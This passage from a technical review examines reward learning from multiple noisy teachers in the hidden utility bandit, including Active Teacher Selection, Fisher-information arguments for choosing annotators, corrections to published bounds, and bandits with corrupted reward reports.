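The accompanying theorem is that the estimated utilities and arm distributions converge to the true ones as T goes to infinity. With unlimited rounds, the learner pulls every arm and gets answers about every pair infinitely often, so the observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities, and the formula in step 3 gives the correct gaps in the limit.

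The theorem needs some conditions that its statement leaves out. The chosen teacher's β must be positive and finite, every pair that step 4 uses must have a positive probability under Q, and the worst item's utility must be exactly u_min. The published formula for step 4 also mistakenly multiplies each gap by u_max/(u_max − u_min), which equals 1 only if u_min is 0. In the paper example, with limits of 1 and 8, the factor is 8/7, so even unlimited data would give utilities of 9, 5.57 and 1 instead of 8, 5 and 1. Deleting the factor repairs the theorem. The error doesn't affect which arm looks best, because it scales every gap equally, but in this example a learner that weighed utilities against query costs would overvalue the gaps by 14%.

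Convergence in the limit is also weak reassurance. In their simulations, Freedman and colleagues ran naive inference with the middle one of the three professors, whose β is 0.01 in the example, and with T at most 200. That leaves about 100 answers, or 33 for each pair of paper types, which gives each estimated gap a standard error of about 35, when the largest true gap is 7. The published pseudocode is worse still, because it spreads the queries over all three professors and uses the answers of only one. Switching to the nearly infallible professor with β = 50 causes the opposite failure, because P̂ is exactly 1 for each pair and the formula returns infinite gaps.

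### Why a noisier teacher can reveal more

There should be a teacher between these two extremes who makes mistakes at a useful rate. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied the choice of teacher in a simpler setting without arms or query costs, where the learner only has to learn the utilities. They found that the most informative teacher is often not the most rational one, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a gap in utility.

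To see how much an answer reveals, one can calculate its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to the unknown quantity. With n answers, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of n times the information per answer. Let Δ be the utility gap between the two items and P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) the probability of a correct answer. When Δ changes slightly, P changes at the rate βP(1 − P). A single answer has variance P(1 − P). The information is the squared rate divided by the variance, which gives

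β²·P(1 − P).

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the same expression. The factor β² grows with the teacher's rationality, because a more rational teacher's answers respond more strongly to the gap, but P(1 − P) shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rare. For a given gap, the product is greatest when βΔ is about 2.4, at which point the teacher answers correctly about 92% of the time.

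The table applies this to the gap of 3 between application and benchmark papers. The third column gives the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 1. The last column gives the number needed for a majority vote to rank the two items correctly with 95% probability.

| β | Chance of a wrong answer | Answers to measure the gap | Answers to get the order |
|---|---|---|---|
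| 0.01 | 49% | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 410 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 130,000 | 1 |
| 50 | 7 in 10⁶⁶ | 6 × 10⁶¹ | 1 |

As β increases, the number of answers needed to measure the gap falls and then rises, while the number needed to learn the order never rises. A noisier teacher can therefore be better only for measuring the size of a gap. A learner that needs just the order should ask the most rational teacher its budget allows.

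Freedman and colleagues say that in their example it will sometimes be more informative to ask the noisy second professor than the accurate third one. This is true for estimating the size of this gap, which takes 40,000 questions to the second professor and 6 × 10⁶¹ to the third. But their simulations last only 1,000 rounds, and a learner that spent every round asking the second professor about this one pair would still end with a standard error of 6.3, about twice the gap. The example demonstrates the principle, but both teachers are nearly useless for this purpose, and a professor with β = 0.8 would need far fewer questions.

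The learner can't look for the teacher with βΔ = 2.4 because it doesn't know Δ. The ideal β is 0.8 for a gap of 3 and 2.4 for a gap of 1. For a gap of 0.05 it is 48, so the professor with β = 50 would be excellent for measuring very small gaps, despite being hopeless for large ones.

Barnett and colleagues deal with this by having the learner keep a probability distribution over the utilities. Before each query, the learner calculates how accurate the distribution would be, on average, after one more answer from each teacher, and asks the teacher who would make it most accurate. When the learner's belief about a gap is a bell curve centred on zero, the most rational teacher is the most informative, because the learner mainly needs to find out which item is better. A rational teacher is also more informative when the belief is very wide, because one answer can rule out a large part of it.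 When the belief is narrow and lies clearly to one side of zero, the order is already settled, and a teacher with β of about 1 reveals more.

They tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with utilities that depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant catered for vegans. The learner could choose among 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4. Over 100 queries, it moved from highly rational teachers to noisier ones as its belief narrowed. Its final estimates were more accurate than those from always asking the most rational teacher, picking teachers at random, or always asking one with β = 1. The method looks only one query ahead and assumes the learner knows every teacher's β.

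Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's belief converges to the truth if it asks random questions of teachers with positive, finite β. Their proof compares the true utilities with a false hypothesis. On average, each answer adds evidence for the truth in proportion to how much their predicted answers differ. If β is 0, the predictions never differ. If β is infinite, they differ only when the two hypotheses rank the items differently, so the answers never rule out a false hypothesis with the right order. However, the proof doesn't account for false hypotheses with the same differences between utilities as the truth, which predict the same answers. If each item has its own utility, as in the hidden utility bandit, the belief therefore converges only up to an added constant.

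All of this depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. If a teacher picks the wrong item 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the mistakes reveal nothing about its size. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cautions that results for Boltzmann noise do not carry over to many other kinds of decision noise.

### How many answers are enough

Freedman and colleagues give two theorems on the number of queries a learner needs. Both use the worst-case accuracy p, which is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all teachers and pairs, and a desired confidence κ. The first is an upper bound on the number of queries t required to learn the utilities:

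t ≤ r(1 − p) / (pκ).

Here r is the number of correct answers that the learner needs in order to work out the utilities. They don't derive r and suggest estimating it from simulations. The second theorem is a lower bound on the number of queries required to get at least one correct answer about each pair of the N items:

t ≥ N(N − 1)·log(κ/p) / (2·log(1 − p)).

Neither bound holds up when checked with a few test values. Suppose the learner needs ten correct answers, teachers are right 90% of the time, and the desired confidence is 95%. The first bound then allows at most 1.2 queries, but ten correct answers require at least ten. With perfect teachers, it allows none. The limit also falls as κ rises, which is the wrong direction.

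The first line of the proof mistakenly requires the probability that the count equals exactly t to be at least κ. It should use the probability that the learner has succeeded within t queries. The probability of any one exact count is usually small. In the test case, no count has a probability above 35%, so the condition has no solution for κ = 0.95. The proof also leaves out the correct answers from its count, because the mean it uses, r(1 − p)/p, is the expected number of wrong answers before the r-th correct one. An exact calculation shows that 13 queries are enough to collect the ten correct answers with 95% probability.

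The second proof requires (1 − p)^t·p to be at least κ, then takes logarithms and divides by log(1 − p). Because this logarithm is negative, the division should reverse the inequality, but the proof doesn't reverse it. With three items, p = 0.7 and κ = 0.95, this gives a lower bound of −0.76 queries. The starting expression is also wrong. The probability of at least one correct answer in t attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^t, but the proof uses the probability of t wrong answers followed by a correct one. With p = 0.7, three attempts per pair give a 97% probability of at least one correct answer.

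Even with the algebra fixed, the bound would be on the wrong quantity, because the learner doesn't know which of the answers it receives are correct. If a professor prefers application papers twice and benchmark papers once, at least one of those answers is right, but the learner has to decide which. A professor who answers by tossing a coin gives at least one correct answer in five attempts with 97% probability, but the answers give the learner no information.

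Another problem is that the worst-case accuracy p is 0.5 whenever a single teacher answers at random, as the first professor in the paper example does, no matter how good the others are. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are informative only if p exceeds 0.5. They say that this holds if at least one teacher has a positive β and at least one pair of items differs in utility. But because p is a minimum, every teacher would need a positive β and every pair would need to differ in utility. A simple remedy is to define p for the teacher the learner asks.

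Sound replacements are easy to derive, at least for a learner that asks one teacher. The two bounds that follow do not come from the paper and are fresh calculations from standard results. The first concerns order. If the learner takes a majority vote over n answers about a pair, the vote can go wrong only if the share of correct answers falls to one half or less, which is p − 1/2 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). To keep the chance of error at or below δ, it is therefore enough to have

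n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

With p = 0.7 and an error of 5%, 38 votes per pair are enough. To get every pair right with 95% probability, the learner can divide the 5% among the pairs. For three items, this raises the number to 52 votes per pair, or 156 in all. These figures are higher than necessary. An exact calculation for a single pair with 5% error gives 17 votes instead of 38.

Xing gives a valid lower bound, showing that any method that identifies the better of two items with an error of at most δ needs at least 4(1 − 2δ)²/(βΔ)² answers. A slightly sharper form requires at least 5 answers for p = 0.7 and 5% error. For small βΔ, both Xing's bound and the one from Hoeffding's inequality grow as 1/(βΔ)², so halving either the gap Δ or the teacher's rationality β roughly quadruples the number of answers.

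The second replacement concerns size. To know a gap to within ε with 95% confidence, the learner needs about

n ≈ 3.84 / (ε²·β²·P(1 − P))

answers, where 3.84 is the square of the usual 1.96 standard errors. For the gap of 3, a teacher with β = 0.8 and ε = 1, that comes to about 79 answers. The formula assumes that n is large enough for the teacher to have made several mistakes.

The same reasoning shows how many answers the learner needs to recommend a conference. ICLR's true lead over ICML is 1.0, and the learner estimates it from the two gaps with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. To be 95% sure that the lead is positive, the learner needs roughly 25 answers about each of the two pairs from a teacher with β = 0.8, or about 43,000 about each from a teacher with β = 0.01. The figure of 25 is optimistic, because that teacher has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 25 answers about benchmark and theory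 papers. The estimated gap is then infinite, and the learner wrongly prefers ICML. Knowing that no gap can exceed 7 would limit this error.

### Estimating a teacher's rationality

These calculations assume that the learner knows β, which it rarely would. Freedman and colleagues therefore give a method for estimating it. Suppose item i is worse than item j, and a teacher wrongly prefers i with probability P. Their estimate is

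β̂ = ln(1/P − 1),

which, by the Boltzmann formula, equals β·(U(j) − U(i)). If the learner knows the gap, it divides by it and obtains β. Otherwise β̂ is the teacher's rationality on an unknown scale. The scale is the same for every teacher who judges the same pair, so the method still gives the ratio between two teachers' β. If one teacher is right 95.3% of the time and another 71.1%, their estimates are 3 and 0.9, and the first has 3.3 times the rationality of the second.

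More answers don't resolve the scale, because the answers depend only on the product of β and the gap. The learner needs some outside knowledge, such as the utilities of two of the items. Response times may also help. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people decided which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took longer when the difference was small.

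A wrong β doesn't affect the choice of arm if all the answers come from one teacher, but it can when the learner combines teachers. Suppose one professor judges application against benchmark papers and another judges benchmark against theory papers. The true ratio of the first gap to the second is 0.75, and the learner switches to ICML if its estimate of that ratio falls below a third. This happens if it overestimates the first professor's β, relative to the second's, by a factor of more than 2.25. A learner that assumes all teachers are alike could plausibly make an error that large, since the most accurate person in Xing's data had six times the effective β of the least accurate.

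The model also gives each teacher a single β for all pairs, but some pairs are harder to judge than others with the same difference in utility, for instance when one answer is fluent but subtly wrong. Xing constructs a case with three items worth 2, 1 and 0 in which the teacher usually picks the better item of every pair, yet the standard fitting method ranks the second item first. This happens because the teacher notices the difference between the second and third items much more readily than the other differences, which makes the second item look better than it is. Naive inference makes the same mistake because it places items by their estimated distance from the worst one and ignores the direct comparison between the top two.

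The COVID-19 vaccine example of Freedman and colleagues shows how easily β can be put on the wrong scale. They treat three kinds of test as teachers and estimate β from each test's published sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, which they interpret as the probability that the test "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one. The resulting values are 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. But the utilities in the example run from 0.5 to 8, and with a gap of 7.5 the antigen test's β implies an implausible sensitivity of 99.995%. With a gap of 1, the three values imply 59%, 79% and 93%, which look like real sensitivities. Freedman and colleagues seem not to have divided by the utility gap when estimating β, so the simulated tests were probably far more accurate than the real ones.

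The method's only test in simulation used two teachers with β of 0.01 and 1. Freedman and colleagues ran a random policy for 1,000 rounds, estimated both values, and rescaled them so that the larger equalled 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they take as evidence of accuracy. But when the estimates are in the right order, the rescaling makes the larger one exactly right, so nearly all the error falls on the teacher whose true β is 0.01. The typical error for that teacher is at least the square root of 0.061, or about 0.25, which is roughly 25 times the true value. Always guessing 0 for that teacher and 1 for the other would give a mean squared error of at most 0.0001.

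The method can still tell a good teacher from a nearly random one, which may be all a learner needs to stop asking the second. Measuring a β as low as 0.01 takes far more answers. On a pair with a gap of 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 2/√n, so it is still 0.25 after 64 answers and falls to 0.01 only after 40,000. A pair with a wider gap would make this teacher's β easier to measure, but the common scale requires both teachers to judge the same pair, and a highly rational teacher would make no mistakes on it.

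## Choosing when to ask and whom to ask

A learner using naive inference decides before seeing any data how long to explore and whose answers to use. Active Teacher Selection (ATS), the method that Freedman and colleagues propose for the hidden utility bandit, makes both decisions again every round. The learner compares all the arms and all the teachers, then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, including the benefit of whatever it would learn.

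### The bandit as a planning problem

ATS first rewrites the bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a general model of acting in a world whose state the agent cannot see. In each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the hidden state, and makes an observation that partly reveals that state. The agent plans with its belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. A robot lost in a building might first walk to a window to find out where it is.

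In the hidden utility bandit, the hidden state is every item's utility and every arm's distribution over items. This state is fixed, so only the learner's belief changes. The actions are pulling an arm and asking a teacher. The reward is the arm's expected utility for a pull and minus the query cost for a question. The observations are the items that the arms produce and the teachers' answers.

The conversion works because teachers answer according to the Boltzmann formula whatever the learner does, so the planner can treat them as part of the environment. If teachers could adapt their answers to teach the learner, the problem would become an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both choose actions to pursue the person's goals. Freedman and colleagues point out that exact planning in such games is far harder.

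### How the learner makes one decision

In the PhD student's problem, suppose the learner already knows what each conference publishes and thinks two sets of utilities are equally likely: application, benchmark and theory papers are worth either 8, 5 and 1, respectively, or 1, 5 and 8.

| Conference | Expected utility if 8, 5, 1 | Expected utility if 1, 5, 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
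| ICML | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| AAAI | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

ICML has the highest average but is not the best choice in either case. A professor's answer would change the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis. If the accurate professor (β = 50) prefers application papers to theory papers, the reverse ordering becomes practically impossible. If the noisy professor (β = 0.01) gives the same answer, the probability of 8, 5 and 1 rises only from 50% to 51.7%. Pulling an arm would not change this belief.

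With γ = 0.99, recommending ICML forever is worth 100 × 4.9, or 490. Asking the accurate professor earns nothing this round, but the learner can then recommend ICLR or AAAI as appropriate and earn 6.3 per round on average. That plan is worth 0.99 × 630, or about 624. No single answer from either of the other professors would change the recommendation, so asking one of them is worth only 0.99 × 490, or about 485, and the learner asks the accurate professor instead.

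In practice, a belief covers far more than two hypotheses, and good plans can involve many questions, so the learner cannot work out every possibility. ATS instead samples possibilities with a planner called POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), which runs simulations to build a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations.

1. Draw one complete set of utilities and arm distributions from the belief.
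2. Choose an action with an upper confidence score like that of UCB1, calculated from the results of earlier simulations.
3. Simulate the item or answer that would follow if the drawn state were true, and move to the corresponding branch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a new branch. Estimate the value of everything after that point with a rollout, which is a quick simulation under a simple fixed rule.
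5. Add up the discounted rewards and use the total to update the average for each action along the path.

After many simulations, the learner takes whichever first action had the highest average, updates its belief with the real observation, and plans again in the next round.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, designed POMCPOW to fix a fault in earlier planners. When observations are continuous, no two simulations produce the same one, so each branch contains only one possible state. The planner then chooses actions as if the next observation will reveal the true state, and more computing time does not correct this. Such a planner would never accept a penalty for asking a teacher, because its value estimates assume it will learn the answer without asking. POMCPOW limits the number of branches and keeps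 many possible states in each, weighted by how well they explain the simulated observations.

The choice of rollout also affects whether the learner asks. In ATS, the rollout finds the arm with the highest expected utility under the current belief and pulls it until the end. If it pulled arms at random instead, it would earn 4.67 per round in the example whether or not the professor had answered, because random pulls ignore the answer. With these rollouts, a planner that looked only one action ahead would value asking at 462 and recommending ICML immediately at 467, so it would not ask. A deeper search would correct some of this error. In Freedman and colleagues' comparison, best-arm rollouts earned more than rollouts that chose random arms or random actions of any kind.

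### Simpler rules for choosing a teacher

An alternative is to ask whoever is most rational. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this rule on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial teachers compared clips of behaviour, and each had a speciality because its β depended on the clips it saw. The researchers trained agents with PEBBLE, an existing algorithm for learning from comparisons, and picked either a random teacher or the one with the highest β for the clips being compared.

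Over five runs, the average final reward on the walking task rose from 259 to 890. On the pole task it rose from 396 to 756, but the runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. The rule also relied on each teacher's true β for every question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say nobody would have with real people.

Always asking the most rational teacher ignores query costs and the information in a noisier teacher's mistakes. The method of Barnett and colleagues, which looks one query ahead, does use that information, and Freedman and colleagues describe it as a one-step approximation to ATS. However, it aims to estimate utilities accurately, whereas ATS is designed to maximize reward, so under ATS accuracy has value only if it can lead to a better choice of arm.

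The difference shows up once the learner knows the order of the paper types. Suppose benchmark and theory papers are worth 5 and 1, and application papers are equally likely to be worth 8 or 6. ICLR then has an expected utility of 5.8 and ICML 5.4. If application papers are actually worth 6, ICML is better by 0.2, so perfect knowledge would raise the average reward from 5.8 to 5.9 per round, or from 580 to 590 over 100 rounds. But every question uses up a round, so even if two questions settled the matter, the learner would average a total of about 578, less than the 580 it would get without asking. One question to a Boltzmann teacher, whatever the teacher's β, adds at most about 1.3 through a better choice of conference and loses about 5.8.

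The Bayes-optimal policy therefore recommends ICLR from the start and never asks, while a learner that optimized only for accuracy would keep questioning noisy professors.

### The recommendation experiment

Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 versions of the paper problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 rounds on each. The versions had the same professors but different utilities and different proportions at the conferences. They compared ATS with naive inference using 50, 100 or 200 rounds of exploration, a learner that chose among all actions at random, and a learner that pulled arms at random and never asked.

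ATS earned the highest discounted reward and ended with the most accurate utility estimates. It chose the best conference about as often as naive inference with 100 or 200 rounds of exploration, and it asked fewer questions early on. Freedman and colleagues report that ATS and the naive learners all identified the best conference, because they chose it about twice as often as random pulls and three times as often as random actions. Random pulls choose the best of three conferences a third of the time, and random actions, which also include asking one of three professors, choose it a sixth of the time. The successful learners therefore chose it in roughly half to two thirds of rounds, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

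Discounting accounts for much of the advantage in reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward at round 100 counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward at round 200 counts 0.13 times as much. The first 200 rounds carry 87% of the total weight. A naive learner spends half its exploration rounds asking questions, which earn nothing, and the other half pulling random arms. The table shows what it would earn with utilities of 8, 5 and 1 if it always chose the best conference after exploring.

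| Learner | Discounted reward | Reward over 1,000 rounds without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm in every round | 660 | 6,600 |
| Naive, 50 rounds of exploration | 501 | 6,398 |
| Naive, 100 rounds | 404 | 6,197 |
| Naive, 200 rounds | 311 | 5,793 |
| Random arms, no questions | 513 | 5,133 |

Even if they chose perfectly after exploring, all three naive learners would earn less discounted reward than a learner that pulled arms at random, though they would easily beat it without discounting. A naive learner that explored for only ten rounds could earn up to 621 in discounted reward, which would have made it a much stronger competitor.

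The naive learners also relied on the noisy professor, whose answers are nearly random. Freedman and colleagues did not test a short exploration phase with the accurate professor, or a version of ATS that could ask only him. Their experiment therefore shows that ATS beats a long and badly advised exploration phase, but not how much of the benefit comes from planning.

A second comparison tested two ways of selecting a teacher. In specific selection, the ATS learner chooses which professor to ask, whereas in general selection it chooses only when to ask and gets a random professor, as in most training on human preferences. The learner earned much more with specific selection. With general selection, it pulled all three arms about equally and usually failed to find the best one.

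Under general selection, however, the learner cannot choose the professor, and it also doesn't know who answered, because the model's observations include only the question and the answer. About 67% of the answers are then correct for every pair of paper types, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the size of the gaps from the error rate. If the answers came with names, the learner could disregard the two unreliable professors and would need about three questions for each useful answer. Recording who answered might therefore recover much of the loss even if the learner could not choose the professor, but Freedman and colleagues did not test this.

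The 20 tasks were also selected so that the first arm was always the best, which would have helped any learner that favoured the first arm, for example when breaking ties. This is unlikely to have helped ATS, because the same planner showed no preference for the first arm under general selection, but shuffling the arms would have ruled it out.

Freedman and colleagues see it as a strength of ATS that it kept asking occasional questions throughout the 1,000 rounds, but an optimal learner would have little reason to do so. A constant discount factor weights future rewards the same way from every round, so the value of a question depends only on the learner's current belief. Once that belief has settled, a question that was not worth asking in one round is not worth asking in the next. The late questions probably come from randomness in ATS's search, which uses a limited number of simulations.

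Freedman and colleagues charged ATS fees of 1, 2 and 3 to query the three professors, then multiplied all the fees. With higher fees, ATS asked less often, took longer to find the best arm and earned slightly less reward.

### The vaccine trial

In the second application, the arms are two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers are three kinds of test. The items are a patient's symptoms: none (utility 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). Vaccine A leaves 90% of patients without symptoms and 10% with a cough, for an expected utility of 7.5. The expected utility is 5.75 with vaccine B and 5.0 without a vaccine. The next table gives each test's parameters and the accuracy that its β implies for two gaps.

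| Test | Price | Cost in the model | β | Accuracy with a gap of 1 | Accuracy with a gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 59% | 94% |
| Antigen test | $42 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 79% | 99.995% |
| PCR test | $62 | 0.31 | 2.54 | 93% | over 99.9999% |

These β values fit a gap of 1, but the gap between no symptoms and a fever is 7.5, which makes even the survey right 94% of the time. Dividing each β by 7.5 would correct the scale. Currently, one PCR test comparing no symptoms with a cough is wrong about 3 times in a million. With the corrected β, it would be right only 84% of the time, and the learner would need the majority result of five tests to be 95% sure.

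Freedman and colleagues also list costs that are a tenth of what their stated method gives. They say they multiplied the dollar prices by 0.05, which would give 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1.

ATS and the learner that vaccinated at random without testing both earned high rewards, with the random learner earning slightly more. Of the two, only ATS found the best vaccine. The naive learners also found it, but they spent many rounds on tests. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random learner earned more than ATS because it avoided high testing costs. With the listed costs, the main cost of testing is the lost round, since a PCR test costs 0.31 and a randomly chosen arm earns 6.08 on average.

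ATS earned less than random vaccination, which has an expected discounted reward of about 608. Always using vaccine A would earn 750. With the simulated accuracies and costs, a learner that tried each arm on ten patients, ran ten PCR tests, and then committed to the arm that looked best would earn about 650, allowing for occasional mistakes. The ATS planner was therefore some way from the best achievable policy on this problem. Freedman and colleagues note that the problem has five times as many states as the recommendation task and is harder to solve.

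A vaccine trial should identify the best vaccine for people who are not in it, but discounted reward measures only the health of the participants, so by that measure it was reasonable not to test. A designer who wants the trial to identify the best vaccine has to assign a separate value to that knowledge or use a measure such as sample complexity.

Finally, the trial does not test whether the learner can measure utility gaps. Vaccine A gives the highest share of symptom-free patients and the lowest share of fevers, and vaccine B is second on both. Knowing only that no symptoms is better than a cough, and a cough better than a fever, is enough to rank the three arms, so a noisier test has no special advantage here.

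### What is proved about ATS

Freedman and colleagues state that the action ATS selects converges to the Bayes-optimal action for the current belief as the number of simulations per decision grows. They say ATS inherits this guarantee from POMCPOW, but the theory of POMCPOW is incomplete. According to *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019), a convergence proof would have to show that both the weighting of possible states and the rules for concentrating the search on promising branches are sound, but the paper proves this only for the weighting. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) still lists a theoretical justification of POMCPOW as missing.

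An older result supports the claim better. A hidden utility bandit with finitely many items has finitely many possible observations, and Silver and Veness proved in 2010 that POMCP, the predecessor of POMCPOW, converges on finite problems if the belief is exact. If the search tree has a fixed depth, more simulations lead to the best plan of that depth, with rollouts used to estimate the value of later steps.

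The guarantee concerns computation. It doesn't limit the reward the learner loses in a given number of rounds, and no finite-time regret bound for ATS exists. Freedman and colleagues explain that such a bound would have to account jointly for the cost of information and the value of later actions. The usual bandit analysis sums each arm's gap times its number of pulls, which doesn't account for an action that earns nothing now but improves later choices.

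A Bayes-optimal learner may never ask, as in the example where application papers are worth 8 or 6, so even perfect planning would not keep regret sublinear on every instance. A useful theorem would instead bound how far ATS falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy with a given number of simulations.

### Larger problems and neglected teachers

ATS represents the belief on a grid of possible utilities and arm distributions, which grows exponentially with the number of items. With eight possible utilities per item, three items have 512 combinations and ten have about a billion, before counting the arms' distributions. POMCPOW's sampling only partly solves this problem. The reward models used to train language models are neural networks, and Freedman and colleagues say that an approximation, such as the disagreement within a group of networks, would have to replace the exact belief update for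 them. They also tested ATS only on problems where the best action is easy to find once the utilities are known, which is not true of training a language model.

Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that if those estimates are biased, the learner will ask some groups too rarely. High query costs can have the same effect. The shared utility function makes this worse because the model cannot distinguish a person with unusual values from one who makes many mistakes. If the system also updates β from the answers it collects, a low early estimate can persist because the learner rarely asks that person again. Freedman and colleagues suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on how the learner distributes its questions.

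### Later work on choosing annotators

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), the learner chooses the question and the teacher together. Each teacher has a separate β for each category of question, rather than a single β, because a lawyer, for example, may judge legal answers well and musical ones badly. The reward of an answer is a weighted sum of d features taken from a language model, and the learner must estimate the weights from a fixed number of comparisons.

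The method follows a principle from the design of experiments called D-optimality, which means choosing data so that the confidence region around the estimated weights has the smallest possible volume. Let z be the difference between the features of two answers and H a matrix that summarises the information collected so far. Asking a teacher with rationality β about this pair shrinks the region most when the following score is highest:

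β²·P(1 − P)·zᵀH⁻¹z.

Here P is the estimated probability that the teacher prefers the first answer to the second. The factor β²·P(1 − P) is the Fisher information from a single comparison, and zᵀH⁻¹z measures how uncertain the learner still is about the difference between the two answers. At each step the learner asks the question with the highest score, updates the weights and recalculates. For any question, the best teacher is the one with the largest β²·P(1 − P), so the most rational teacher is not always the most informative. Liu and colleagues prove this, which supports what Barnett and colleagues found in simulation.

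Liu and colleagues also prove that their estimate is D-optimal in the limit of many comparisons. Its confidence region is then no larger than it would be if the learner chose only the questions or only the teachers and picked the other at random. They show that, with high probability, the policy the learner adopts after n comparisons has an expected reward at most order √(d log n / n) below the optimum.

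That guarantee requires a pessimistic policy, which rates each option by a low but plausible estimate of its reward. UCB1 uses a high estimate instead, because it can correct an overestimate by pulling the arm again. Here the learner can't do that, because it collects no more data after the last comparison. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a policy that used the estimated rewards directly did not improve with more data, even though the estimates did.

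These theorems assume that the learner knows every β and that the features can express what people want. They also don't address when to ask, because the number of comparisons is fixed and the learner receives no reward while collecting them. Still, they suggest what a regret bound for the hidden utility bandit might look like. If each of n questions took up a round, and the learner then committed to a policy with a shortfall of about 1/√n per round, it would lose on the order of n + T/√n over T rounds. Choosing n to minimize this loss makes it of order T^(2/3), the same rate as for paid observations. This rough calculation applies to a learner that asks all its questions before acting, and it gives no bound for ATS.

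Most other recent work chooses which questions to ask, but not whom to ask. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) claims the first guarantee for this kind of active learning in which the number of labels depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, but it does not choose among annotators. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that many models of teacher selection still assume that a teacher has the same expertise in every context.

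There is little evidence from real annotators. Liu and colleagues report that estimating each β from the data gave better reward estimates on PRISM, a dataset that records which annotator gave each answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses simulated answers without errors, but it also tests several methods on labels from a crowd of human annotators, without modelling differences between the annotators. None of the methods predicted those labels well, and choosing questions actively was no better than choosing them at random.

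## Reward reports that have been corrupted

The teachers in the hidden utility bandit make random mistakes, so the learner can work out the truth from enough answers. Reports can also be systematically wrong, because a sensor is faulty, a fraudster wants to promote a product, or users scramble their answers to protect their privacy. In the models that follow, each pull yields a number that may differ from the reward. How well the learner can do depends on whether it knows exactly how reports relate to rewards, knows only a limit on the total difference between them, or knows neither.

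### Known distortion

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies the first case. Each arm a has a true mean reward μ(a), and its reports have mean g_a(μ(a)), where g_a is a corruption function that the learner knows. The learner sees only the reports, but its regret is calculated from the true rewards.

The function that corrupts the rewards may differ between arms. Suppose an advertising system loses half of all clicks on ad A and none of those on ad B. If the true click rates are 8% for A and 4% for B, the system records 4% for both. A learner given these loss rates doubles A's recorded rate and correctly picks A.

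The learner therefore has to tell whether an arm's reports differ from what they would be if that arm were as good as the best one. For rewards of 0 or 1, Gajane and colleagues prove that the regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on every instance is eventually at least log T times

Σ Δ(a) / d(g_a(μ(a)), g_a(μ*)),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly observations from a coin with the first probability rule out a coin with the second. If g_a maps μ(a) and μ* to the same value, d is zero and the bound is infinite, because no number of reports can show that arm a is inferior.

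To exclude this, Gajane and colleagues assume that each function is continuous and strictly monotonic (always rising or always falling), so the learner can invert it. Their algorithm, kl-UCB-CF, builds a confidence interval around each arm's average report, converts it into an interval for the true reward, and pulls the arm whose converted interval has the highest upper end. The regret of kl-UCB-CF and that of a version of Thompson sampling both match the lower bound to leading order.

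The main example is randomised response, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive questions. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and lets a second toss decide the answer on tails. Each answer is correct with probability 3/4, and a true mean of μ produces reports with a mean of 0.25 + 0.5μ. Two arms with means of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore have average reports of 0.60 and 0.45. The lower bound on regret rises by a factor of about 4.2, from 1.56 log T to 6.57 log T, because the gap between the reports is half the gap between the rewards.

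If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of reporting a 0 and a 1 correctly, the function that maps an arm's mean reward to its mean report has slope s = p₀ + p₁ − 1, and an arm with gap Δ adds regret of order log T / (s²Δ). Balancing this against TΔ gives worst-case regret of order √(KT log T)/|s|. The dependence on T stays near √T, unlike in the active bandit, because every pull provides some information unless s = 0, in which case the reports provide no information about the rewards. A source that inverts every report has slope −1 and is as useful as an accurate one if the learner knows about the inversion.

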